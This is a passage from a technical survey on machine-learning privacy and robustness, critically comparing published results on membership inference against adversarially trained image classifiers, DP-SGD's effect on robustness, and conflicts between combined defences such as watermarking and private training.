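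Jebreel and colleagues also require the attack to need only a practical amount of computation and the target to be a model that someone would plausibly deploy. LiRA with 63 shadow models falls into their most computationally demanding category. They count a model as competitive if its accuracy is within 5% of the best available, or at least about 94.5% on CIFAR-10. Every network in the retest falls short of that. These are good reasons to doubt that an outsider would attack such a model, but they matter less for the choice between defences, because DP-SGD at 88.3% accuracy loses no more accuracy than HAMP and leaks a tenth as much.

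In real medical data, some people appear to be much more exposed than others. Knolle and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) found that membership inference was nearly perfect for some patients. *Memorisation bias in medical AI (2026)*, which builds on that work, adds that training on a patient's past records also changes the model's predictions for that patient's future records, even when the patient's health has changed. A single record may therefore be too small a unit to protect. DP-SGD as described above clips each record's gradient separately, so a patient with twenty scans in the training set can influence the model up to twenty times as much as a patient with one. To give both the same protection, the program would have to clip each patient's combined contribution.

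## Robust training and the exposure of training members

DP-SGD limits how far any one photograph can move a network's weights, whereas adversarial training tends to do the opposite. It requires the network to give the right answer throughout the neighbourhood of every training photograph, so each photograph shapes more of what the network learns. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested whether this makes training members easier to identify. It did in most of their experiments, at least as measured by the attack's average accuracy.

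### How a robust network gives its members away

Adversarial training can enforce constant answers only around training photographs, and this constancy generalizes poorly to new ones. The CIFAR-10 network that Song and colleagues studied most closely withstood a gradient attack with r = 8 on 96% of training photographs but only 47% of test photographs.

The gap is smaller on unaltered photographs. The robust network classified over 99% of training photographs and 87% of test photographs correctly, compared with 100% and 95% for an ordinary network. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an attacker who calls a photograph a member whenever the network classifies it correctly would be right about 56% of the time against the robust network and 52% against the ordinary one. Real attacks do better because they use the network's confidence, which reveals more than its answers do.

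Song and colleagues also measured the influence of individual photographs. They removed ten from the training set, one per class, retrained the network and recorded how much its confidence on those photographs changed. They did this six times, covering 60 photographs. Removing a photograph changed the robust network's confidence on it more than the ordinary network's.

### Membership advantage on three datasets

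The simplest of their attacks classifies a photograph as a training member when the network's probability for the correct label exceeds a threshold. A second attack first alters the photograph with the standard gradient attack, then applies the threshold to the altered version. It exploits the fact that a robust network usually stays confident when a training photograph is altered slightly, but often does not when a new one is.

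The third attack applies only to verified defences, which calculate a limit on how badly the network can do anywhere within the radius and train it to improve that limit. The attacker runs the same calculation and uses the guaranteed minimum probability of the correct label as the score.

The study covered three empirical methods, including standard adversarial training and TRADES, and three verified ones. Besides CIFAR-10, it used Yale Face, a set of 2,414 portraits of 38 people under different lighting, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The measure of leakage was the membership advantage:

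advantage = 2 · (attack accuracy − 50%)

Guessing at random gives an advantage of zero, and a perfect attack gives 100%. The best attack on the standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was right 75.67% of the time, so its advantage was 2 · 25.67% = 51.34%. The best attack on the ordinary network was right 57.43% of the time, so its advantage was 14.86%. The table shows the best attack on each network.

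| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Advantage | Relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | Ordinary | 98.3% | 55.9% | 11.7% | |
| Yale Face | Standard adversarial | 96.7% | 68.8% | 37.7% | 3.2 times |
| Yale Face | Verified, interval bounds | 85.8% | 76.1% | 52.1% | 4.5 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 92.2% | 57.1% | 14.2% | |
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard adversarial | 90.9% | 64.5% | 29.0% | 2.0 times |
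| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.0% | 57.4% | 14.9% | |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 87.3% | 75.7% | 51.3% | 3.5 times |

The 4.5 figure comes from a single verified method on a small dataset of faces, and much of it depends on the third attack. The simple attack has an advantage of 20.9% against the same network, 1.8 times its advantage against the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the simple attack alone has an advantage of 49.8%, so the leak there hardly depends on altering the photographs.

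Song and colleagues conclude that all six methods increase leakage. This holds for Yale Face, but on Fashion-MNIST the verified methods did not increase it. Attacks on the verified networks were right 50.6% to 52.7% of the time, less often than attacks on the ordinary network. The verified networks had not learned their training data well, with a clean accuracy of only 75% to 90% on the training pictures, so the attacks had little difference between members and non-members to exploit.

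### Radius, network size and the robustness gap

Song and colleagues varied the training radius on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy at each network's own training radius.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.7% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 91.2% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
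| 8 | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

A larger radius goes with more leakage, but the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images also grows, from 18 points to 49. Another experiment kept the radius at 8 and attacked only some of the training images. When the program attacked half of them, robust accuracy on test images was 43.2% and the membership attack was right 67.2% of the time. Attacking all of them raised these figures to 46.6% and 75.7%. Robust accuracy on the training set rose far more than on test images, from 75.9% to 96.1%.

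TRADES had almost the same clean and robust accuracy on test images (88.0% and 46.5%) as standard adversarial training. But its robust accuracy on training images was only 76.1%, and the best membership inference attack was right 67.1% of the time, compared with 75.7% for standard adversarial training. Networks that are similarly robust on test images can evidently leak very different amounts of information about their training data.

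Network size matters because a small network cannot fit every attacked version of its training images. As Song and colleagues widened the network, both membership inference accuracy and robust accuracy on the training set rose. Fitting the data at r = 8 took a network four times as wide as at r = 2.

Training set size also helps to explain the verified results. When Song and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 training set to 10,000 images, a verified method could fit them, and attack accuracy was 78.5% at r = 0.75, compared with 71.5% for ordinary training. It fell to 72.7% at r = 1.5, where the network fitted its training images less well.

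If the gap causes the leak, narrowing it should reduce the leak. Song and colleagues trained networks to produce similar raw scores for ordinary and attacked images. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.7%, while membership inference accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.5%, below the ordinary network's 57.1%. Clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points. On Yale Face, robust accuracy also improved and membership inference accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1%, but the attack's advantage over random guessing was still more than twice that for the ordinary network.

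They also tried dividing the raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which makes the network less confident without changing its answers. This made their attacks less accurate. However, the lower accuracy is not good evidence of privacy, because an attacker who sees all the probabilities and knows the constant can multiply the logarithms of the probabilities by the constant and rescale to recover the original values.

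### Per-record attacks on robust networks

With equal numbers of members and non-members, the advantage equals the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR). Like average accuracy, it therefore doesn't show whether an attacker can identify any members with confidence. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) acknowledged that aggregate accuracy hides large differences in risk between records.

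*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this matters. On an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, an attack equivalent to the simple attack above was right 75.5% of the time, but its TPR was only 0.14% at an FPR of 0.1%, barely better than guessing. LiRA, the per-record likelihood-ratio attack, was right 80.3% of the time and had a TPR of 25.7% at the same FPR.

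They then used LiRA on four kinds of adversarial training. For each kind, they trained 128 networks on random halves of 60,000 photographs and attacked ten of them, using the others as shadow models. Two of the methods use adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, so that small changes to the final weights have little effect. The table gives robust accuracy for r = 8 under a 20-step gradient attack, and TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

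| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | CIFAR-100 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Standard adversarial | 82.2% | 38.8% | 23.8% | 51.3% | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 80.0% | 45.2% | 17.9% | 49.0% | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 82.6% | 45.9% | 10.6% | 54.4% | 23.9% | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 80.5% | 48.8% | 12.4% | 51.3% | 23.3% | 57.5% |

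The main 2019 result, that adversarial training exposes more training members than ordinary training, still holds under the better measurement. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can identify about 7,100 of 30,000 members after standard adversarial training, compared with about 2,500 after ordinary training, while wrongly flagging 30 non-members. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, adversarial training doubles the true-positive rate (TPR) from 5.3% to 10.6%.

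Among the robust networks, AWP does better than standard adversarial training on both CIFAR datasets, with higher clean accuracy, higher robust accuracy and a much lower TPR. On CIFAR-10, its TPR varied too much between the ten target networks (a standard deviation of 3.5 points) to show whether AWP leaks more than ordinary training. Average attack accuracy, at 72.1% for AWP and 63.3% for ordinary training, would have suggested that it does.

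Li and colleagues also examined which photographs adversarial training makes easier to identify as training members. It made little difference for a picture of a camel that was already easy to identify from the ordinary network. Pictures of a raccoon and a train, which the ordinary network had barely memorised, became much easier to identify. Adversarial training thus seems to spread exposure to more typical records. Mislabelled canaries would be a poor way to measure this, because nearly all of them can already be identified from an undefended network.

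These figures could still be too low. Li and colleagues attacked the robust networks with unaltered photographs, but Song and colleagues had found that altered copies often reveal more. An attack that combined altered copies with per-record calibration might find more members, and the extra leakage might differ among the four methods.

### When theory predicts more leakage

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proves that robust training can either increase or decrease overfitting in a simple task. Each of d features follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ², where the label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier learns one weight per feature, of limited size, from n examples. Hayes measures overfitting by the loss gap, the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on training examples:

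ordinary gap = K · e^(−nμ²/2σ²)

robust gap = K · [ e^(−n(r−μ)²/2σ²) + e^(−n(r+μ)²/2σ²) − e^(−nμ²/2σ²) ]

K is the same in both lines and shrinks as n grows. In ordinary training, the sign of a weight depends on whether the feature, multiplied by the label, averages above or below zero in the sample. That average is usually close to μ, so with enough data no single example is likely to change the sign. Robust training penalises each weight in proportion to r, which adds a threshold at r. If r is between zero and 2μ, this threshold is closer to μ than zero is, so a single example is more likely to decide which side of it the average falls on.

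With μ = σ = 1, r = 0.5 and ten training examples, the robust gap is about 42 times the ordinary gap. At r = 2μ, however, the robust gap is smaller than the ordinary gap for every training set size. Hayes concludes that robustness need not reduce privacy.

The example at r = 2μ supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to. Once r reaches μ, an attacker can move both classes to the same average, so no classifier can have more than 50% robust accuracy. Hayes acknowledges that his large radii can change the true class of an example, and says he is studying the effects of the training procedure rather than the robustness it achieves.

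For smaller radii, robust training reduces the gap only when data are scarce relative to the noise. If σ = 10μ and r = μ/2, it reduces the gap with fewer than 100 examples and increases it with more than about 110. Experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. At r = 8, robust networks were less vulnerable to membership inference than ordinary ones when the training set had 200 to 500 photographs, but more vulnerable when it was larger.

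The theory also assumes that the attacker can use one loss threshold for all records. Hayes defends this assumption by showing that separate thresholds changed attack accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But average accuracy is a poor test of the assumption, as the comparison between the simple attack and LiRA showed. According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, the average gap between training and test losses predicts LiRA's success for some networks, but predicting it for networks whose members nearly all end up with low loss requires looking at the tail of the distribution.

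*Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, also from 2020, does assert a general trade-off. It links greater robustness to a larger differential-privacy ε, and a larger ε to weaker limits on overfitting. But a weaker limit permits more leakage without showing that any occurs. The paper's experiments again measure average attack accuracy.

### Is robustness or overfitting to blame?

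Robust training may expose more of a network's training members because the network overfits, so a method that generalises better could avoid some or all of the added exposure. Another claim is that robustness itself reduces privacy, so any method that makes a network more robust must expose more of its training members. The overfitting explanation has more support, although it is incomplete.

If robustness itself were responsible, networks with similar robust accuracy should leak similar amounts. On CIFAR-100, AWP with and without TRADES gives similar robust accuracies of 23.3% and 23.9%, but TPRs of 57.5% and 39.9%. The network that leaks less also fits its training photographs less closely, with a clean accuracy on them of 85.3%, compared with 95.9% for the other. Reviews still state without qualification that leakage increases with robustness. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and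 Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this pattern across both empirical and certified defences, but the results for AWP and for the verified networks on Fashion-MNIST do not support it.

The radius experiments are the best evidence for the first claim. Li and colleagues, too, found that the TPR tended to rise with the radius, at least up to 8. But a larger radius makes the training images harder to fit in a way that generalises, so these experiments cannot separate the two explanations. (Image reconstruction also closely tracks robustness, as *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reports, though it exposes different information.)

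Overfitting is more than the gap in clean accuracy between training and test images, because a network can memorise unusual photographs and still generalise well. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and r = 0.25, the verified network of Song and colleagues had a slightly smaller gap than the ordinary network, yet the simple attack was right 76.1% of the time on the verified network and 71.5% on the ordinary one. Li and colleagues compared networks trained with different kinds of altered images, such as blurred labels or masked patches. On CIFAR-10, they found a correlation of only 0.22 between the accuracy gap and LiRA's success, compared with 0.71 for an attack based on confidence alone.

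For networks in general, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that standard measures against overfitting greatly weaken LiRA without reducing accuracy. Early stopping is an obvious measure to try on robust networks, since it is known to reduce overfitting in adversarial training. Song and Mittal recommend it as a baseline for privacy defences, after finding that one purpose-built defence did no better than early stopping. Neither Song and colleagues nor Li and colleagues include an early-stopped robust network in their main comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the leakage early stopping would remove.

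Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, conclude that current robust training methods harm privacy, but that a robust, accurate and private method could still exist. AWP makes this more plausible but doesn't prove it. In the tests with LiRA, no robust network had a lower TPR than the ordinary one. AWP came close, but its clean accuracy was 10 points lower. An ordinary network trained for more privacy at some loss of accuracy might leak much less. In the retest by Aerni and colleagues, DP-SGD had 88.3% clean accuracy and a TPR of 0.7% on ordinary photographs. The two studies used different training sets and networks, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the undefended network is too lenient a baseline for judging AWP's privacy.

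## Private training, robustness and defences used together

Aerni and colleagues retested DP-SGD by measuring how much the trained networks leaked about their training data, but did not measure how easily altered images fooled them. Three other teams have compared the robustness of private and ordinary networks and reached opposite conclusions.

### Evidence that private training makes networks easier to fool

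Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained two small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, one in the ordinary way and one with DP-SGD. The private network had a clipping limit of C = 1, a noise multiplier of m = 1.3 and ε below 5. A 40-step gradient attack gave these accuracies, with the radius on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Radius | Ordinary | DP-SGD |
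|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 26 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| 51 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 77 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The gap between the private and ordinary networks grows from 2.6 points to 19.5 at a radius of 26, then closes because both networks fail. The private network was also less accurate on images altered by fog, blur and other changes not designed to fool it. Its average accuracy over 31 such changes was 74.7%, against 90.7% for the ordinary network. On brightened images, it was 27.6% against 96.7%. These tests involve no attack, so a weak attack cannot have distorted the results.

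However, when Tursynbek and colleagues raised the clipping limit well above 1, accuracy under a single-step gradient attack stopped falling as the radius grew. They concluded that some settings of DP-SGD might improve robustness.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger suspected gradient masking in networks trained with differential privacy (*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, 2021). They trained two network designs on MNIST with several noise levels and clipping limits. On their own design, with clipping limit C = 10 and noise level m = 2 or 3, the gradient attack stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached a 100% success rate, even at a radius of 77.

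They then used the Boundary Attack, which sees only the network's answers. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original digit, keeping it on the wrong side of the boundary. The table shows how often it succeeded with a total change of at most 1. (Total change here is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.)

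| Training | Their own design | LeNet design |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 27.5% |
| C = 1, m = 1.3 | 21.6% | 38.5% |
| C = 10, no noise | 17.0% | 41.2% |
| C = 10, m = 1.3 | 86.9% | 57.2% |
| C = 10, m = 2 | 98.3% | 65.2% |
| C = 10, m = 3 | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The networks that had seemed to resist the gradient attack were among the easiest to fool. In three further networks with C between 5 and 7, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. A gradient-based attack that searches for the smallest successful change needed larger changes against these networks (1.34 to 1.82) than against the ordinary one (1.20), so they looked more robust under this attack too. But the Boundary Attack fooled them on 81% to 95% of images.

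However, for a given batch size and number of steps, ε depends on the noise multiplier m and not on the clipping limit C, because DP-SGD scales the noise to C. The networks with m = 1.3 therefore have the same ε at C = 1 and C = 10, although the attack succeeded on 21.6% of images at C = 1 and 86.9% at C = 10. That increase comes from a poor choice of C rather than from privacy. At C = 1 the evidence is mixed. When Boenisch and colleagues allowed a total change of 2, the attack succeeded less often on the private networks than on the ordinary ones, by 12 points on their own design and 4 on LeNet.

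### Private networks that withstand attacks

In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) report 90% clean and 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. They started from a network pre-trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures and trained only a final linear layer on the private photographs. Robust accuracy was measured for a total change of 0.5 to each image, at which a comparable ordinary network scored 63%.

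They searched for the clipping limit and learning rate (the size of each training step) that gave the highest robust accuracy at r = 2, and did the same for the learning rate of the ordinary network. For comparison, they also used settings that Tramèr and Boneh had chosen in 2020 for clean accuracy. The next table gives robust accuracy at three radii, with ε = 2 for the private networks:

| Training | Clean | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 |
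|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned for accuracy | 94.6% | 59.6% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 93.4% | 89.1% | 83.1% | 67.0% |
| DP-SGD, adversarial training | 90.5% | 83.8% | 75.6% | 53.6% |

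Private training reduced robustness when the settings were chosen for accuracy, as the earlier teams had found. When the settings were chosen for robustness, the private network did better than the ordinary one at every radius. At r = 2, the radius used for tuning, it was ahead by only 1.3 points, and its clean accuracy was 4.6 points lower.

Bu and Zhang call private networks Pareto optimal, but compare them only with networks trained without attacks. The ordinary network with adversarial training has higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than either robust private network in the table, so it dominates them.

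The robust accuracies are also surprisingly high. At r = 8, 67.0% would put a single trained layer just above RobustBench's 12th-place network, which needed 100 million synthetic images for training. All six attacks in the study use gradients, and a gradient-free attack might have given lower accuracies.

Bu and Zhang trained every layer of a network on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. At r = 2, the private networks had 1.3% robust accuracy and the ordinary ones 1.2%. Both failed on nearly every image, so this comparison is not informative about whether private networks are almost as robust as ordinary ones, as Bu and Zhang describe them. Against a total change of 0.25, the private network at ε = 2 had 47.0% robust accuracy and the ordinary one 66.9%. Lower clean accuracy accounts for perhaps 12 points of this 20-point gap.

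Their theory explains how clipping could help. They consider a linear classifier for two classes, one of which varies more than the other, and train only the constant that sets the position of the boundary. In ordinary training, examples from the more variable class have larger gradients and move the boundary further. A very small clipping limit gives every example equal influence, so the boundary settles in a different position. That position is the most robust one possible for some perturbation radius, which may not be the radius a user cares about. The analysis also omits the noise. If the result carries over to real networks, the benefit comes from clipping, and a network trained with clipping but no noise would have it too.

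### Which differences explain the disagreement

The main experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Tursynbek and colleagues | Boenisch and colleagues | Bu and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| Public pre-training | None | None | ImageNet |
| Layers trained | All | All | Last only |
| Clipping limit | Mostly 1 | 1 to 10 | Tuned, 0.25 or less |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | Tuned |
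| Attacks | Gradient | Gradient and gradient-free | Gradient |
| Radius | 26 to 77 | Up to 128 | 2 to 16 |
| Baseline | Ordinary, same learning rate | Ordinary, same learning rate | Ordinary, tuned for robustness |

Pre-training is the most visible difference, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because some private networks were also more robust than ordinary ones when Bu and Zhang trained small networks from scratch with C = 0.1. On MNIST at r = 16, robust accuracy was 82.1% for the ordinary network, 77.7% for the private one at ε = 2 and 85.8% at ε = 8. On Fashion-MNIST at r = 8, it was 47.2% for the ordinary network and 54.6% and 60.5% for the two private ones.

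Tursynbek and colleagues used pre-training in a separate CIFAR-10 experiment and still estimated that the private network's boundaries were 11% closer to the test images. That estimate is doubtful, because they report an average distance of 0.268 measured by the largest change to any pixel and 0.178 measured by the total change, and the first cannot exceed the second.

The training settings explain more. Bu and Zhang trained the last layer at ε = 2 with several learning rates, rescaling every gradient to the same length so that the clipping limit no longer mattered:

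| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| 1/16 | 91.8% | 78.9% |
| 1/8 | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| 1/4 | 92.5% | 58.3% |
| 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |

Going from 1/8 to 1/2 raises clean accuracy by 0.2 points but lowers robust accuracy by 46 points, with no change in privacy. A researcher who chose by clean accuracy alone would pick the least robust network in the table.

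The noise offers a plausible explanation. At each step, DP-SGD adds noise to every weight with a standard deviation of

learning rate · m · C / B

where B is the batch size. Some of this noise makes the network respond to patterns that hardly occur in ordinary images. It then does little harm to clean accuracy, but an attacker can add exactly those patterns. This would account for the results of Boenisch and colleagues, who kept the learning rate at 0.05 while they raised C. On their own design with C = 10, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 17.0% of images without noise and 86.9% with m = 1.3. It would also explain why Tursynbek and colleagues found that a smaller clipping limit reduced robustness when they kept the amount of noise fixed, since the useful part of each step shrank and the noise did not.

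The choice of attack also matters, but it probably did not cause the disagreement. Boenisch and colleagues found gradient masking at high clipping limits, while Bu and Zhang used low limits in the networks they tuned for robustness. AutoAttack's self-adjusting gradient attack also gave almost the same CIFAR-10 results as the simpler gradient attack. Running a gradient-free attack on Bu and Zhang's tuned networks would still be the obvious check.

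DP-SGD therefore often makes a network easier to fool when people tune it only for clean accuracy, but it does not always do so. The evidence that it makes a network more robust is weaker. In the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST comparisons where private networks were more robust, they also had lower clean accuracy, and an ordinary network that lost as much accuracy might have become just as robust.

### Training for privacy and robustness together

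Adversarial training and DP-SGD can run in the same training loop. Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, studied what this does to learning in a simple case. A linear classifier separates two classes with a margin γ, the distance from the best boundary to the nearest example. For a small learning rate η, they prove that the average training loss after t steps is at most about

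ordinary training: (1/ηt) · (log t / γ)²

adversarial training: (1/ηt) · (log t / (γ − r))²

Here r limits the total change to an example. With γ = 1 and r = 0.1, adversarial training raises the bound by 23%. Making either kind of training private adds a term of about η · d · s², where d is the number of inputs and s is the standard deviation of the noise. This term does not shrink with more steps, and it grows with image size. The increases from privacy and robustness mostly add together. But Hayes and colleagues do not claim that these upper bounds are tight, so the bounds do not show that any loss is unavoidable.

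On MNIST, an ordinary network had 99.0% clean accuracy, an adversarially trained one 99.2%, a private one 96.1% and one with both defences 94.4%. Adversarial training therefore lowered the private network's accuracy by 1.7 points but did not lower the ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, adversarial training also improved robust accuracy less when training was private. Hayes and colleagues cite a stronger theoretical result by Ghazi and colleagues, who showed that learning a linear classifier both privately and robustly takes more data than learning it with either property alone.

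*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2020) introduced StoBatch, an early method for larger networks. StoBatch adds randomness to the inputs and to the network's hidden layers. Bu, Li and Zhao proposed a simpler method, DP-Adv, in 2021. It replaces each photograph in a batch with an adversarially altered version, then takes an ordinary DP-SGD step.

DP-Adv's designers reported better accuracy and robustness than StoBatch. Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, tested it on a four-layer network, with ε = 3 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 1 for the other two datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then, where they measured it, robust accuracy:

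| Data | DP-SGD | Adversarial training | DP-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 99.1% / 94.6% | 94.7% / 73.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.9% | 85.7% / 76.7% | 72.5% / 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.6% | 66.0% / 33.7% | 43.1% / 24.4% |

Adding privacy to adversarial training reduced robust accuracy on all three datasets, by as much as 30 points on Fashion-MNIST. DP-Adv had lower clean accuracy than DP-SGD alone, but the table gives no robust accuracy for DP-SGD, so it does not show how much robustness DP-Adv adds to a private network.

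Thakkar and colleagues also say that DP-Adv lacks a formal privacy guarantee, a concern anonymous reviewers raised when its designers submitted it to ICLR. The attack that alters the photographs uses no privacy protection, and over many rounds the network learns from many altered versions of the same photograph. Together, these versions might reveal more about the photograph than the reported ε allows.

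The objection does not seem to hold for the algorithm above. The altered version of a photograph depends only on that photograph, its label and the current weights, and the weights already come from private steps. Replacing one training photograph therefore changes only one clipped gradient in any batch that contains it, which is all that the proof for DP-SGD requires. The privacy accountant also counts repeated use of a photograph, as in ordinary DP-SGD. The guarantee would fail if the attack on one photograph used information from others in the batch, or if several altered versions each contributed a separately clipped gradient. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) list Bu and colleagues' combination of DP-SGD and adversarial training as keeping the guarantee. They also describe a method by Wu and colleagues that avoids the problem of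 multiple versions by averaging their gradients before clipping.

Thakkar and colleagues tested for leakage with a membership inference attack based on a confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was about 50% against both DP-SGD and DP-Adv, no better than guessing. They then repeated the attack on each class separately, treating the class as a group of related images, and its accuracy was 50% to 52%. This does not test the concern about many versions of one photograph, and average accuracy can hide a few badly exposed records. The differential privacy guarantee is much better evidence, if it holds. At ε = 3, it limits any attacker to a true positive rate of about 2% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

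### Other pairs of defences

Companies may also want to prove that somebody has stolen their model or used their data. *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2023) pairs each of three methods for proving ownership with DP-SGD and, separately, with adversarial training, but does not combine DP-SGD with adversarial training.

- **Watermarking** trains the model on 100 unrelated images with random labels. The owner later checks whether a suspect model gives the same labels.
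- **Radioactive data** makes slight changes to some of the training images, 10% in these experiments. A model trained on them has a lower loss on the changed images than on the originals.
- **Dataset inference** does not alter the model. The owner tests whether the suspect model treats the owner's training images differently from new ones, judging by how far they are from its decision boundaries.

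A combination counted as a conflict if it lowered clean or robust accuracy by more than 10 points, or watermark accuracy by more than 30 points, compared with using one defence alone. For the other two methods, a conflict meant that the owner could no longer prove ownership with enough confidence.

| Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark accuracy, alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
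| Watermark accuracy, with DP-SGD | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| Watermark accuracy, with adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| Robust accuracy, with a watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| Robust accuracy, with radioactive data | 95% | 69% | 81% |

The conflict between watermarks and DP-SGD is expected, because the watermark relies on the network memorising images with random labels, which DP-SGD is meant to prevent. These images are much like the canaries that Aerni and colleagues used to measure leakage. Adversarial training left the watermark intact, but on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 the watermark made the network considerably easier to fool. Szyller and Asokan suggest that the randomly labelled images give the attack more ways to reach a wrong answer.

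Radioactive data still worked with DP-SGD but not with adversarial training, which replaces all the training images with altered ones and so removes the owner's changes. Dataset inference worked with both, but it also wrongly flagged models that innocent parties had trained on separate data of the same kind, so its compatibility is of limited use.

Whether two defences conflict depends on the thresholds used. With ten classes, an unrelated model would match about 10 of the 100 watermark labels by chance, and the probability of it matching 30 or more is less than one in a million. An owner could therefore still identify a copied MNIST or Fashion-MNIST model after private training, even though the defences were judged to conflict. The 12 matches on CIFAR-10 are too close to the number expected by chance to identify a copy.

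Two of the CIFAR-10 baselines are also questionable. The network trained with DP-SGD alone had 38% clean accuracy, which makes it an unlikely target for theft. The adversarially trained network had 82% robust accuracy at r = 10, whereas the best network on RobustBench, which is far larger, has only 73.7% at the easier r = 8. The attack was probably weak, in which case the 17-point loss from adding a watermark may depend as much on the attack as on the network.

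Szyller and Asokan tried weaker settings for each defence and found none that suited both. Using DP-SGD for the main data and ordinary training for the watermark images worked better, raising watermark accuracy to 97% on MNIST, 99% on Fashion-MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10. They wondered whether the resulting model was still differentially private. It should be for the main data, because the ordinary training steps use only the watermark images and the already private weights. The watermark images have no protection, but they don't need it because they came from other public datasets.

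### Predicting which defences will combine

Testing every pair of defences takes a lot of work, and testing every triple takes far more. In a 2024 survey, *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan looked for common causes of the ways a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others. They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation are behind many of these side effects. The conflict between watermarks and DP-SGD fits this conjecture, since watermarks need memorisation and DP-SGD limits it. The tendency of adversarial training to make it easier to tell which examples a model was trained on also fits.

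Duddu and colleagues turned to the practical question of which defences a developer can combine without changing them. A simple rule from earlier work says that two defences are compatible if they act at different stages: before, during or after training. The rule fails for watermarks, which change the data before training but conflict with defences applied during it. Their own method, Def\Con, looks for two causes of conflict:

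- The later defence removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on. Watermarks, for instance, use the same mechanism as backdoor attacks.
- The later defence undoes a change that the earlier one made, as adversarial training does to radioactive data.

They tested Def\Con on eight combinations from earlier studies and on 30 that they evaluated themselves. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on combinations that work and on those that do not, was 90% and 86% respectively. The simple rule scored 40% and 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so beating it is not difficult. The 90% is also based on only eight cases. If five were of one kind and three of the other, a single mistake among the five would produce that score.

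The answers used to check predictions also need checking. In their survey of earlier work, Duddu and colleagues say that adversarial training conflicts with watermarks because it suppresses them, but in the experiments they cite, the watermark survived and robust accuracy fell. A method can therefore predict a conflict correctly for the wrong reason, and a developer who relied on that explanation would check the watermark instead of robust accuracy.

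A yes-or-no answer about whether two defences conflict also leaves out the training settings. The survey cites Hayes and colleagues as evidence that differential privacy conflicts with adversarial training, but it lists several methods that combine the two. The results for clipping limits and learning rates suggest that the two can conflict under some settings and work together under others. Def\Con is probably most useful for choosing which combinations to test first.

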